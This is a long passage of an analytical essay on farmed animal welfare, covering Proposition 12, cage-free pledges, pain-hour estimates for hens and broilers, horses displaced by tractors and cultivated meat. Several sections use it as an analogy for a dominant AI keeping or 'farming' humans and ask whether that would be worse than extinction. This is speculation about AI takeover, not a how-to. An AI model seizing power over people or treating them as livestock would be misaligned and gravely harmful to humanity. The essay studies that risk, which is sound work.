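The figures for pork are more contested. The National Pork Producers Council, the industry's lobby group, cites a university study in which California prices for the cuts covered by Proposition 12 rose by nearly 20%, according to Straight Arrow News' *The $30M fight over pigs, pork and state power*. That is far more than the 2% Norwood cites for keeping sows in groups. One Missouri farmer told Moynihan (2026), in *‘If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market’*, that he gets about 5% more for hogs he sells in California. Even if the hog made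 up half the shop price, this premium would raise that price by only 2.5%.

His premium may not be typical, but housing probably explains only part of the increase. Packers have to keep compliant pork separate all the way to the shop. They may also have to recover the extra housing cost for a whole pig from the few cuts that California's law covers, because ground pork and sausages are exempt.

Critics of the pork industry cite US Department of Agriculture data showing that about 27% of producers already comply with California's law. The state has only about 12% of the US population, so there may be enough compliant farms to supply it, although the 27% is a share of producers, not of sows. Triumph Foods, a Missouri meatpacker, claims that its pork sales in California fell sharply. According to The New Lede's *Court narrows meat industry lawsuit over California’s animal welfare law*, the company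 also blames the law for a "2-3% decline" in California's share of national fresh pork sales. That share fell by perhaps a fifth if the figure means percentage points, but hardly changed if it means per cent. Triumph is suing to overturn the law, so it has a reason to emphasise the damage.

### The fight over the state laws

The US Supreme Court upheld Proposition 12 by five votes to four in 2023, but opponents have kept trying to overturn it. The Trump administration sued California in 2025, arguing that a federal law on egg inspection overrides the state's egg rules. According to Law & Crime's *Judge nixes Trump lawsuit against agriculture rules*, a judge dismissed the suit because the government had not shown that the rules harmed it. The challenge continued, and on 2 October 2026 a judge refused to dismiss it but let California appeal on whether the government has the right to sue (Atkins,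 2026, *9th Circ. Invited To Take A Crack At Feds' Calif. Egg Law*). Later that month, a different federal judge dismissed the government's similar case against Michigan. None of these rulings settled whether federal law overrides the state rules.

Congress could settle the matter for pork. In April 2026, the House of Representatives passed a farm bill that included the Save Our Bacon Act, which would stop states from imposing housing standards on livestock raised elsewhere. The Senate's agriculture committee left the act out of its version in September. At the end of November, the two chambers still had to agree on a bill. They had less than three weeks before the holiday break, and Democrats were due to hold a majority in both chambers from January.

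Some of the act's supporters argue that it is better for the animals. *Farm Bill advances without controversial act amid welfare row* (Vet Times, 2026) reports that the American Veterinary Medical Association calls Proposition 12's requirements "not scientifically based" and says they limit vets' freedom to adapt care to each animal. Farmers could use such flexibility to benefit sows, but most pregnant sows in the United States still live in stalls.

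In 2021 campaigners in Arizona promoted a ballot measure that would have made keeping hens in cages a crime. The state's largest egg producer agreed to back a milder bill, which failed, and the agriculture department then wrote a cage-free rule itself. In November 2026 a state judge struck down the rule because legislators had never specifically authorised it, not because of any finding about hens' welfare.

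### Company pledges on eggs and chicken

Companies have kept many of their egg pledges, but measures of their progress vary widely. Campaigners at The Humane League (2026) count 92% of US pledges due by 2024 as fulfilled. Compassion in World Farming's tracker puts companies' average progress worldwide at 79%. But FarmingUK's *Global food giants lag behind on animal welfare commitments, report warns* describes a benchmark of 149 food companies in which 69% of those using eggs had promised to go cage-free and only 18% had fully done so.

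These figures can all be right. The first leaves out pledges that aren't due yet, and the second counts partial progress. The third includes companies in Asia and elsewhere that have barely started, and doesn't count partial progress, even for a company that is 95% of the way to meeting its pledge.

McDonald's and Starbucks had switched to cage-free eggs by 2024. Chick-fil-A missed its 2026 target and partly blamed bird flu, although caged hens made up about 75% of the birds lost to the disease and only about 55% of the flock. The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026) lists Hershey, Danone and Campbell's among the manufacturers that kept their pledges, and says that Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods removed theirs and missed a 2025 deadline.

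Pledges on chicken have mostly failed. The Better Chicken Commitment, which ten animal welfare groups launched in 2017, asks companies to use slower-growing breeds and give the birds more space by 2026. Fewer than 5% of signatories in the benchmark reported substantial progress across its main standards. In February 2026, 18 British restaurant brands, including KFC, Nando's and Burger King, withdrew from the commitment together. The Ecologist's *Food brands break Frankenchickens promise* quotes campaigners who say these companies had done nothing to change breeds since signing.

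The companies replied that slower-growing birds need more feed and water and cause higher emissions, and that there aren't enough of them. According to FarmingUK, such breeds make up around 5% of British production. But farmers have little reason to raise more of them until large buyers place orders, so the companies' own delay is partly causing the shortage. M&S is on track to meet the commitment, and Waitrose has already met it in full, the only British supermarket to do so according to The Ecologist's *KFC has chickened out on welfare promises*.

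Going cage-free seems to raise the cost of eggs by at least as large a percentage as using a moderately slower-growing breed raises the cost of chicken, so cost doesn't obviously explain why egg pledges did better. But eggs are a minor ingredient for Hershey, whereas chicken is most of what KFC sells. Laws also supported the egg pledges. States with a little under a quarter of the US population ban the sale of eggs from caged hens, so farmers had to build cage-free barns whatever the companies did.

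If people in those states eat as many eggs as other Americans, the laws account for at most about half of the cage-free flock. The rest of the hens supply companies with pledges and shoppers who pay extra. Those shoppers probably include most buyers of organic eggs, which come from 21.9 million of the 148.8 million cage-free hens that the USDA (2026) counted in June.

### How far human indifference goes

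People aren't wholly indifferent to farmed animals, so farming may understate the harm a wholly indifferent agent would do. If nobody had cared, European hens would probably still be in bare cages, and so would many of the American hens that now live in barns. An indifferent agent would keep animals in whatever conditions made production cheapest, and no voters would push it to improve them.

These votes can also be read more hopefully. Most Americans who voted for better conditions for hens had probably kept buying eggs from caged ones, so their concern was weak, at least when they shopped. Even that weak concern changed how millions of hens live, because a vote made everyone pay and the cost to each person was a few dollars a year. An AI with even a slight concern for humans might likewise treat them much better if doing so took a tiny share of its resources.

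Both readings can be true because they are about different agents. In Lusk and Norwood's model, the first applies when λ, the weight given to the animals' own preferences, is exactly zero, and the second applies when λ is slightly higher.

The reforms have also been narrow. All the EU's hens and all the cage-free hens in the United States together number about 540 million, or 6% of the world's laying hens. Hardly any broilers, which are far more numerous, have been switched to a different breed. Even for hens, leaving the cage doesn't end the harm, since most still break their keel bones. Unreformed farms are therefore a fairly good guide to how animals fare when people are indifferent to them, and human concern has so far changed most farms only a little.

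People who cared about the animals also needed power over farmers to change anything. Californians could put a measure on the ballot, and large companies could refuse to buy eggs. In every case the pressure came from humans who could reward or punish the farmer, not from the animals. Humans kept by a single dominant AI would have no such outsiders, so any restraint would have to come from the AI's own goals. The situation would be closer to that on farms if several AIs had power over one another and at least one of them cared about humans.

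These data don't separate concern for animals from other motives. A company may drop caged eggs to avoid a campaign against its brand, and some voters may have supported Proposition 12 for food safety. Once farmers have paid to comply with a welfare law, they have a financial reason to defend it, whether or not they care about the animals. Michigan's egg farmers spent millions of dollars on new barns, and their association was "very happy" when the judge threw out the federal challenge to the state's law. The Missouri hog farmer opposes the Save Our Bacon Act partly because he would lose his Californian premium.

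## Are these lives worth living? Estimates of time in pain and the philosophical dispute

The strong form of premise 3 is that some farmed lives are worse than no life at all. The argument about AI depends on this form, because a merely unpleasant captivity might still be better than extinction. Californians could vote to give hens more room under Proposition 12 without deciding whether a hen in a battery cage would have been better off never hatching. Testing the stronger claim means adding up an animal's injuries and frustrations over its whole life and weighing them against whatever it enjoys.

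### Counting hours in pain

Wladimir Alonso and Cynthia Schuck-Paim of the Welfare Footprint Institute, a research group, have made the most detailed attempt at the adding up. They use "pain" for any unpleasant feeling, including fear, hunger and boredom, and divide it into four levels:

- Annoying pain is easy to ignore most of the time, and the animal can still enjoy other things.
- Hurtful pain is on the animal's mind most of the time. It still eats and forages, but does less of what it would like to do.
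- Disabling pain takes priority over almost everything else and prevents all enjoyment.
- Excruciating pain is unbearable even for a few seconds, like the pain of severe burns.

The researchers list the main harms in an animal's life and split each one into stages, since a broken bone hurts more on the first day than in the sixth week. Alonso and Schuck-Paim, in *Pain-Track*, used a fracture to introduce the method in 2021. For each stage they read the available studies and estimate three quantities, which they multiply:

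hours at a given level = length of the stage × share of it spent at that level × share of animals affected

Adding the results for all stages gives the average animal's hours at that level from that harm.

Take broken keels in battery cages. By these estimates, a hen that breaks her keel spends 2,248 hours in Hurtful pain from it and 159 in Disabling pain during her laying life. The figures imply that about 40% of battery hens have a fracture, so for the average hen:

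- 2,248 × 0.4 ≈ 899 hours of Hurtful pain
- 159 × 0.4 ≈ 64 hours of Disabling pain

The Hurtful figure ranges from 530 to 1,269 hours, and even that range may be too narrow. For furnished cages, the estimates imply that half of hens have fractures, but the Danish dissections found them in 81%. Using 81% would raise the Hurtful total for those cages from 1,124 hours to about 1,800. That may be too high, because the dissections also found small breaks that may hurt less, although many of the hens had more than one fracture.

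An average can also mislead. By the same estimates, about one battery hen in fifty dies of acute peritonitis, an infection of the abdomen, and spends over two hours in Excruciating pain. Averaged over the flock, this comes to two or three minutes per hen, but almost no hen experiences that amount.

### The totals for hens and broilers

The totals below cover all the harms during a hen's laying period of 40 to 60 weeks. The aviary column subtracts the hours that, according to *Welfare Footprint Project*, a hen avoids by living in an aviary.

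| Level of pain | Battery cage | Cage-free aviary |
|---|---|---|
| Annoying | 6,667 hours | 2,022 hours |
| Hurtful | 4,052 hours | 1,739 hours |
| Disabling | 431 hours | 156 hours |
| Excruciating | about 3 minutes | about 3 minutes |

The battery column comes to over 11,000 hours, but a hen that lays for 50 weeks is awake for only about 5,600. The method counts the same hour twice if a hen has a broken keel and is also frustrated because she can't forage, so dividing the total by the length of her life doesn't give the share she spends in pain. Our World in Data's *Do better cages or cage-free environments really improve the lives of hens?* concludes that caged hens spend most of their lives in pain. This is still right on the institute's assumptions, since lack of room to move causes 12 hours of Annoying pain a day by itself.

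Injuries account for little of a battery hen's time in pain. About three-quarters of her Hurtful hours, and of her Disabling hours, come from being unable to do things she wants to do. Being unable to forage accounts for 2,240 of the Hurtful hours. Any judgment of battery cages therefore depends mostly on how much hens mind these frustrations, which was the hardest thing to measure in the experiments.

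The nest is the most important case because lacking one accounts for an estimated 324 of a caged hen's 431 hours of Disabling pain, at nearly an hour a day. Cooper and Appleby's hens worked hard for a nest, but 40 minutes before laying they worked only about as hard as they did to get home after missing a meal, and few people would say that a missed meal prevents all enjoyment. Their demand was stronger just before laying, so the Disabling label might fit part of that hour. If all the pain from lacking a nest were only Hurtful, a battery hen would have about 108 hours of Disabling pain, fewer than the aviary hen's 156, assuming that hardly any of the aviary hen's comes from lacking a nest. The aviary would still be much better overall because hens there have much less Hurtful pain.

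*Impact of the better chicken commitment and the adoption of slower-growing breeds* (Schuck-Paim and Alonso, 2022) compares fast-growing broilers with breeds that take 56 days to reach about 2.5 kg. Each slower-growing bird spends at least 33 fewer hours in Disabling pain, 79 fewer hours in Hurtful pain and 25 fewer seconds in Excruciating pain. *Improving hen welfare* gives similar reductions as percentages, from which we can calculate rough totals for a conventional broiler of 50 hours of Disabling pain, 340 of Hurtful, 300 of Annoying and half a minute of Excruciating. If the bird lives for six weeks, it spends a little over an hour a day in Disabling pain, about the same as a battery hen.

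Slower-growing birds live longer, but by these estimates they spend more time than faster-growing birds only in the mildest level of pain, about 15 extra hours. The benefit of a healthier body outweighs the harm of the additional days on the farm.

Later work has mostly applied the method to new questions. In a 2025 article in *Nature Food*, the method's inventors and several colleagues, including Cleo Verkuijl of the Stockholm Environment Institute, estimate that slower-growing breeds and related standards prevent 15 to 100 hours of intense pain for each extra dollar spent per kilogram of meat. They again give a minimum of 33 fewer hours per bird, so this isn't independent confirmation of the 2022 figure. Another 2025 paper applied the method to trout that suffocate in air at slaughter. *The Welfare Impact of Heat Stress in South American Beef Cattle* (2026) applies it to cattle without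 shade, and counts only the discomfort of being too hot, not any illness that follows.

The existing totals for hens start when a hen begins to lay, so they leave out the first 20 weeks or so of her life. The Welfare Footprint Institute's forthcoming book, *The Welfare Footprint of the Egg*, will be a much larger account, covering 140 kinds of experience from hatchery to slaughter, including those of breeding birds and male chicks. More than 60 scientists have contributed to it.

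### Would other scientists get the same numbers?

The method makes its assumptions visible, but many of them are still guesses. The Welfare Footprint Institute's *Quantifying pain in laying hens* notes in its preface that very few studies record how long a disease or injury lasts, and even fewer explore how intense the pain is. The literature on cannibalism in hens, for instance, is large but contains little information on how long the victims take to die.

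William McAuliffe tested how much the results depend on who does the estimating. As he reports in Rethink Priorities' *Interrater reliability of the Cumulative Pain Framework*, three animal welfare scientists who hadn't used the method before redid four of the published estimates for chickens. He chose the four at random, told the scientists not to read the originals, and limited them to the studies that the originals had cited. For each pair of raters he then calculated how far their uncertainty ranges overlapped:

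overlap = length of the range they share ÷ length of the range they cover between them

If one scientist estimates 10 to 20 hours and another estimates 15 to 25, they share 5 hours out of 15, an overlap of a third. In most cases the average overlap was below a half. A value that one scientist considered plausible was more likely than not to fall outside another's range, which suggests that the scientists were overconfident.

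The scientists agreed fairly well about the intensity of brief, severe harms, such as a fracture while workers empty the shed. They disagreed more about the long-lasting harms, chronic peritonitis and heat stress, often over whether the pain was Annoying, Hurtful or Disabling. This disagreement seriously weakens judgments about whole lives, because long-lasting harms account for nearly all the hours in pain.

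The institute's figures were usually lower than the scientists', so it doesn't seem to have exaggerated how much animals suffer. It is less clear whether its estimates are biased towards reform. The main reform it recommends is slower-growing broiler breeds, and it estimated much less pain from heat stress in these birds than the scientists did. General caution could also explain that difference. To tell which explanation is right, independent raters would have to judge the same harm in both the conventional and the reformed system, which they didn't do here.

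Three raters and four harms are a small sample, and some choices of method may affect the estimates more than who the rater is. In the hen book, two simultaneous fractures count as twice as much pain as one. In 2023 Schuck-Paim and Alonso argued that simultaneous pains partly suppress each other because an animal's attention is limited. If so, the hen totals are too high, most of all for battery cages, where the overlap is greatest.

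### From four totals to one verdict

The totals don't show whether a hen's life is worth living. The Welfare Footprint Institute's *Welfare Footprint Framework*, a glossary of the method, specifies that hours at different levels of pain should not be merged into a weighted score. This avoids having to decide how many hours of Annoying pain are as bad as one hour of Disabling pain, which nobody knows. Some philosophers think no number is high enough, just as no number of mild headaches would be as bad as being tortured. If they are right, the four levels don't belong on a single scale.

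But anyone who wants to compare a life with no life has to put the levels together somehow. Suppose ten hours of Annoying pain are as bad as one hour of Hurtful pain, and try two invented sets of weights for the worse levels:

| One hour of Disabling pain equals | One hour of Excruciating pain equals | Battery hen's total | Aviary hen's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Hurtful hours | 100 Hurtful hours | 6,000 | 2,400 |
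| 10 Hurtful hours | 100,000 Hurtful hours | 14,000 | 8,500 |

Suppose also that an hour of contentment is as good as an hour of Hurtful pain is bad. Under either set of weights, even 5,600 hours of contentment, a hen's entire waking life, would not outweigh the pain of a battery cage. Under the first set, an aviary hen's contentment would outweigh her pain if it filled a little under half of her waking life. Under the second set it could not, and three minutes of Excruciating pain would make up more than half of her weighted total of pain.

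Even the result for the battery hen is uncertain. If her frustrated wants were only Annoying, her total in the first row would fall from 6,000 to about 2,300. She would then need at least 2,300 hours of contentment, in a cage with little to enjoy except food and the company of other hens. That seems unlikely, but nobody has measured it. The framework has a matching scale for pleasure, from Satisfaction to Bliss, but the published hen totals include only pain. They also leave out some harms, so the true total could be higher.

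A battery hen's life is probably worse than no life, assuming that hens mind their frustrations a good deal. The lives of aviary hens and broilers could be better or worse than no life.

### Judging a whole life directly

Others have judged animals' lives as a whole instead of adding up their experiences. In 2009 the Farm Animal Welfare Council, which advised the British government, proposed sorting farm animals' lives into three classes: a good life, a life worth living and a life not worth living. It recommended that every farm animal have at least a life worth living, judged from the animal's own point of view, and that a growing number have a good life.

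This was a higher standard than preventing cruelty, because it required that the animal have enough of what it wanted as well as what it needed. But it set a target for farms without establishing how many animals fell short, and it is harder for an inspector to judge whether a hen's life is worth living than to check whether she has a nest.

In their 2011 book *Compassion, by the Pound*, the economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk scored the lives of farm animals on a scale where a score below zero means the animal would be better off not existing. Beef cattle scored above zero and hens in battery cages scored below it. This ranking is plausible because cattle spend much of their lives outdoors and can walk, graze and keep company with other cattle. The position of zero is much more open to dispute, because someone has to imagine whether the good in an animal's life outweighs the bad.

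These scores at least count pleasures, unlike the pain totals, and battery hens fare badly by both measures. They also show why a single answer for all farmed animals would be misleading. Farmers kill more than 200 chickens for every cow, so most farmed lives could be worse than nothing even if most beef cattle have good lives.

### Does eating animals benefit them?

Some people argue that demand for animal products benefits farmed animals, because they owe their existence to it. The Victorian writer Leslie Stephen remarked that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon". If nobody ate pigs, farmers would breed hardly any.

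The philosopher Nick Zangwill has developed this into an argument that people have a duty to eat meat. Sheep are conscious, so their lives can go well or badly. He thinks that most sheep in New Zealand have good lives and wouldn't exist if people didn't eat them. People and sheep have therefore long benefited each other, and Zangwill believes that such a history creates duties, much as being raised by parents creates a duty to care for them. If an animal could suddenly speak and protested against being killed, he would answer that it has enjoyed a life made possible by the practice of eating its kind, and would be a free rider if it escaped.

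Zangwill limits his argument to animals with good lives. He accepts that it may not apply to factory farms and estimates that at least around 5% of meat comes from farms where it does. So he can defend eating New Zealand lamb and still agree that a battery hen's life is worse than no life at all. His argument counts against the idea that being kept for use is always bad for the animal, but not against premise 3.

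Henry Salt, a campaigner for animals, answered Stephen in an essay called "Logic of the Larder". He thought it was nonsense to compare existence with non-existence. Someone who is already alive can be glad to exist, but before an animal is conceived there is nobody to benefit. Salt also pointed out that slave breeders and cannibals who bred their victims could use the same argument, and that parents could use it to justify almost any treatment of their children.

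The second objection is very strong against the claim that benefiting someone gives you a right to kill them. Zangwill replies that humans have special rights because they can reflect on and revise their own thinking, and that no group of humans depends on being eaten. But this reply doesn't settle the case of parents. If giving a child life and a happy upbringing doesn't entitle a parent to demand anything in return, it is unclear why giving life to a sheep should.

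Salt's first objection is also a problem for premise 3. If existence and non-existence can't be compared, we can't say that a battery hen would have been better off never hatching, however much she suffers. Jeff McMahan, a more recent critic, also holds that an animal that doesn't yet exist has no interest in being created. Zangwill answers that a happy sheep's existence can simply be good, without being good for anyone who was waiting to exist. The same answer defends premise 3, since a miserable hen's existence can simply be bad. It would be odd to insist that there is no reason against creating a creature whose whole life is agony.

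Gaverick Matheny and Kai Chan argued in 2005 that many farm animals probably have lives not worth living, and that raising the others takes up land where wild animals could have lived. Someone who wants as many animals as possible to exist should therefore spend money on something other than meat. This argument holds only if wild animals' lives are good. In *The moral limitations of in vitro meat*, a post on an Oxford University ethics blog, Levinstein and Sandberg think wild animals often lead awful lives, so replacing well-kept livestock with wildlife might make things worse.

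### Views on which happy lives don't count

Both Stephen and Zangwill assume that creating a happy animal is a good thing. Many people doubt this. Sotala and Gloor describe several views that give less weight, or none, to creating happiness. They lead to different verdicts on farming:

| View | A life with more suffering than happiness | A mostly happy life that ends in slaughter |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness and suffering count equally | Worse than no life | Better than no life |
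| Creating happy beings has no value, but creating miserable ones is bad | Worse than no life | No better than no life |
| Happiness can never make up for torture | Worse than no life | Worse than no life if it includes torture |
| Happiness is only the absence of suffering | Worse than no life | At best as good as no life |

The second view explains why many people feel obliged to help a sick child but not to have more children. Philosophers have found it very hard to turn this view into a consistent theory. David Benatar's version is consistent but extreme, because it implies that any life containing suffering harms the one who lives it. He holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it. Zangwill objects that the number 7 also lacks pain, and that there is nothing good about its lacking pain.

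On the third view, the suffering of a few animals could make a whole farm unjustifiable. If one hen in fifty dies in pain comparable to torture, it doesn't matter how pleasant the other 49 lives are. A farmer would have to rule out such deaths before breeding any hens, which is impossible in practice.

The middle column is the same in every row, so the strong form of premise 3 doesn't depend on choosing between these views. On all of them, if a battery hen's suffering outweighs her happiness, it would have been better not to create her. They differ on the happy sheep, and so on whether anything is lost when a farmed species disappears.

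### Happy people who will be killed

Levinstein and Sandberg worry about that loss. They welcome meat grown in tanks because it could end factory farming, but regret that it would leave the world with almost no pigs, cows or chickens to be happy. They would prefer humane farming if it were affordable. An obvious objection is that the same reasoning seems to recommend farming people. Almost everyone would think it terrible to give humans happy lives on a farm, keep them ignorant of their fate and slaughter them after a few decades.

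Levinstein and Sandberg give two replies. Chickens live from moment to moment, so replacing one happy chicken with another may lose little, whereas humans have plans that end when they die. More importantly, people can have children without killing them, so the farm is much worse than the alternatives. But if the only choice were between human extinction, or something close to it, and a large population of fairly happy humans who would eventually be killed, they think extinction would be worse.

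If the people really are happy, it is hard to deny that the farm is better than extinction. Everybody alive today will die in any case, and on the farm they would have some good decades first. Even someone who sees no value in creating happy people can prefer the farm for the sake of those already living, if extinction would kill them sooner. Others might still think that the farmer wrongs these people and violates their rights, but that is a judgement about the farmer's conduct, and an outcome can involve a terrible wrong and still be better than extinction.

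The claim that an AI farming humans would be worse than extinction therefore depends on showing that the humans would be miserable. Being used and eventually killed wouldn't be enough to make their lives worse than extinction. If they were as badly off as battery hens probably are, extinction would be the better outcome, and the difference would grow with time because a farm that breeds its inhabitants adds a new generation of bad lives every few decades.

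We also can't infer how miserable humans on such a farm would be from what happens to hens. A human prisoner might spend years dreading the lorry, which a hen doesn't know is coming. The people in the thought experiment are happy partly because nobody has told them what is coming. But humans in bleak conditions can also talk, fall in love and hope to escape, which a caged hen can't do in any comparable way. People who were already alive when the farm began could say whether they wanted to go on living, which would be a better test than pain-hours.

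Some readers of the Oxford post objected that the choice was too narrow. One pointed out that hobbyists would still keep chickens for shows, and another that a few consumers who insisted on real meat would be enough to save the species. The same objection applies to the human version, since an agent able to keep billions of people alive would rarely have to choose between slaughtering them and letting them die out. The thought experiment therefore ranks two outcomes without showing that either is likely.

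## What happened to working and farmed animals when substitutes appeared

American farms had 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918 and fewer than 3 million in 1960. Farmers had kept nearly all of them to pull ploughs, wagons and reapers, and tractors took over that work. This decline is therefore a good test of how long people keep animals for their usefulness once a substitute is available.

### Horses and tractors

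The table combines animal counts from *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, with figures from *Reshaping the Landscape*, by the economic historians Olmstead and Rhode (2001).

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | almost 26 million | 11% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 88% |
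| 1960 | under 3 million | 97% |

Horse numbers fell much faster in towns and mines than on farms. The number of horses living outside farms fell from about 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925, by which time cars and trucks were common. Farms took longer to replace horses because early tractors could plough a field but couldn't weed between rows of growing corn. A general-purpose tractor that could do this went on sale in 1924, and rubber tyres made tractors useful for hauling in the 1930s. According to Southeast AgNet (2026), the number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954, roughly when they began to outnumber horses and mules.

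Horses also became cheaper as tractors spread. After adjusting for inflation, a mature horse cost less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915, and the price of feed fell too. This kept horses competitive for a while, and in 1940 about a quarter of the farms with horses or mules also had a tractor. Working animals lasted longest in the South, where labour was cheap and many cotton and tobacco farms were too small to pay for a tractor.

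The fall in price ended most horse breeding. Olmstead and Rhode compare what a horse would sell for with what it cost to raise:

q = price of a mature horse ÷ cost of rearing a colt

They jokingly call this ratio "Dobbin's q", after Tobin's q, a similar ratio that economists use for investment in general. If rearing a colt costs $100 and a grown horse sells for $80, q is 0.8 and the breeder loses $20. They estimate that a permanent 10% fall in q reduced the number of foals, relative to the size of the herd, by about 7 to 9%. By the mid-1920s, the number of registered stud animals in six important breeding states was typically less than a third of what it had been ten years earlier. Around 1930, breeders were producing only half the foals needed to keep the population steady. The average working animal was about 9 years old in 1923 and over 12 in 1935.

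The horse population shrank mainly because few foals were born. In 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered only about 19,000 horses and mules, 6% of the number that Csorba counts as disappearing from farms that year. The share reached 49% in 1956, and most of the meat went into dog and cat food. These percentages probably overstate the share of deaths due to slaughter at these plants, because the number that "disappeared" is the net fall in the population each year, which leaves out deaths offset by births.

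Olmstead and Rhode think farmers' affection for their horses helps explain the low slaughter figures. Many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor. But this only benefited horses that were already alive, since hardly anyone was fond enough of horses to breed replacements they didn't need.

Nothing in these records suggests that farmers treated working horses better because tractors had arrived. The remaining horses did work less. In 1956, about two-thirds of the farms that still used horses worked them on fewer than ten days a year. Whether the horses were better off on their idle days depends on whether they spent them in a field or a stall, which nobody recorded. Farmers also had less reason to pay a vet to save an animal that was losing its value.

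For decades, farm horses ate the crops from about 22% of harvested American cropland and grazed some 80 million acres of pasture. After substitutes replaced the horses, farmers gave most of that pasture to dairy cows and beef cattle.

Horses didn't die out when tractors took over their farm work. The United States had 5.3 million horses and other equines in 1999, including 3.2 million on farms, more than farms had in 1960. People kept almost all of them for recreation, and a tractor can't replace a riding horse because the rider wants the horse itself.

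### Insulin

From the 1920s, people with diabetes injected insulin that drug companies extracted from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria that carried a gene for it. Over the next few decades, this and similar products replaced animal insulin in most countries. The new insulin wasn't cheaper at first, but it was the same molecule that human bodies make, and its supply didn't depend on slaughterhouses.

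The change made no visible difference to the number of pigs. Farmers raised pigs for meat, and the pancreas was a by-product, so the same number of pigs went to slaughter whether or not anyone bought it. A substitute shrinks a population only if it replaces the use that pays for keeping the animals. The change did not improve the pigs' welfare either, since the drug companies that bought the glands had no say in how farmers housed the animals.

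### Cultivated and plant-based meat at the end of 2026

People make money from most farmed animals by selling their meat. Companies make cultivated meat by taking cells from an animal and growing them in tanks called bioreactors, in a liquid culture medium that supplies sugars, amino acids, fats, vitamins and salts. When the Good Food Institute, a charity that promotes alternatives to conventional meat, published GFI's *2026 State of the Industry report* (2026), seven companies had permission to sell cultivated meat across Singapore, the United States and Australia.

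Sales of cultivated meat are tiny. The first sale in an American shop lasted one day in November 2025, when a Californian grocer offered eight meatballs for $13.99, according to Opeyemi's *Lab-Grown Meat Is Hitting Grocery Shelves*. Even these were plant protein mixed with cultivated pork fat. British regulators have so far approved cultivated meat only for pets. Some pet food there already contains cultivated chicken, and BusinessGreen's *Lab-grown Wagyu gets tails wagging with regulatory approval for UK pet food* (2026) reports that the company Ivy Farm won approval for beef in November. The European Union's food safety authority could publish its first opinion on a cultivated product, duck cells for foie gras and pâté, in early 2027, according to FoodIngredientsFirst's *A very good time to invest* (2026).

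Italy and Hungary have banned cultivated meat. So have eight American states, most recently South Dakota, whose ban runs until mid-2031, according to Ojo's *8 States Now Ban Lab-Grown Meat*. WLRN's *Appeals court upholds Florida’s ban on lab-grown meat* (2026) reports that Florida's agriculture commissioner, who owns a farm, argued that his state's ban would protect farmers from an influx of manufactured meat. A federal appeals court refused to suspend that ban in March 2026, but a wider challenge by the producer, Upside, continues, according to Fusaro's *Upside Loses One Battle Against Florida Ban on Cultured Meats*. The Horse Association of America campaigned against tractors in the 1920s and failed, but farmers were buying the tractors. Farmers today have good reason to oppose cultivated meat, because it would put many of them out of business.

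Investors have mostly stopped funding cultivated meat. Annual funding fell from $989 million in 2021 to $82.6 million in 2025 according to AgFunderNews' *Cultivated meat deep dive*, or from $1.8 billion to $74 million according to Green Queen's *Cultivated Meat Outlook*. Two of the best-funded companies, Believer Meats and Meatable, closed in December 2025. SCiFi Foods, which was developing a burger of cultivated beef and plant protein, had closed in 2024 because it couldn't raise enough money to bring it to market, according to FoodNavigator's *Cultivated meat’s casualties* (2026). These failures are good evidence that producing cultivated meat is not yet profitable, though they are weaker evidence that it never will be.

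Plant-based meat is struggling too, even though companies already know how to make it in large quantities. Revenue at Beyond Meat, one of the best-known producers, fell 8% in the third quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, according to *Beyond Meat Q3 Loss Narrows; Revenue Declines 8%* (2026). One company's sales can't represent the whole market, but an investor interviewed by AgFunderNews also thinks the market looks smaller than it did five years ago.

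### Why growing cells is expensive

The medium used to be the most notorious cost. It can be calculated as:

medium cost per kg of meat = litres used per kg × price per litre

GFI reports that several companies claimed in 2025 to have growth medium for $0.20 a litre or less, over 99% cheaper than a few years before, which implies an old price of more than $20 a litre. If we assume for illustration that a kilogram of cells needs 20 litres, the cost of medium per kilogram has fallen from over $400 to $4.

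The tanks are harder to make cheap. The largest cultivated meat plant in the world, in Sydney, grows quail cells in a 20,000-litre tank. If each batch ends with 50 grams of cells per litre, or one tonne in total, and the plant completes 40 batches a year, the tank produces 40 tonnes a year. A shed that raises seven flocks a year of 20,000 broilers, each weighing 2.5 kg, produces 350 tonnes of live chicken, nearly nine times as much. The shed can also be dirty, because chickens have immune systems. Cells in a tank don't, so a few stray bacteria can ruin a batch.

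Some companies once planned tanks of 250,000 litres to spread the cost of equipment over more meat. Most now prefer to run many smaller, cheaper ones. GFI says there is still little reliable data on equipment costs, so any forecast of the final price is uncertain.

Aleph Farms, an Israeli company, cites an independent cost model that projects cultivated beef grown in 5,000-litre tanks would cost $6.45 a pound to produce, with a gross margin of 47% if it sells at the same price as conventional beef. This implies a selling price of about $12 a pound ($6.45 ÷ 0.53), which is what people pay for steak. Aleph gave these figures while it was raising money, and they are for a planned factory. An investor quoted by AgFunderNews says conventional chicken costs about a dollar a pound to produce "on a good day", and doesn't think cultivated chicken makes sense unless its costs fall dramatically.

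Companies have therefore started with expensive products such as steak, foie gras and bluefin tuna. This makes business sense but would do little for most farmed animals. Most farmed land animals are chickens, so cultivated beef could take over the entire beef market without helping them.

### Would advanced AI end animal farming?

In 2026 animal advocates and people who work on AI safety argued about whether AI would remove these obstacles and make animal farming obsolete. Some advocates think farming would probably survive. Robots and a better understanding of biology could make cultivated meat cheap, but they could also make farmed meat cheap by building sheds, tending animals and improving breeds. If a year's supply of either cost a rich person about $10, a difference of 25 cents wouldn't matter, and people would buy whichever they liked better. By one estimate, only 13% of today's consumers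 would prefer cultivated meat.

One advocate gives an 80% chance that advanced AI makes cultivated meat possible and a 40% chance that, if so, cultivated meat or another animal-free method comes to supply most meat. The chance of both is therefore 32%. A more hopeful writer puts the second figure at 70%, which raises the combined chance to 56%. Even if animal-free methods supplied most meat, farms that kept 49% of their current output would still kill about 43 billion land animals a year.

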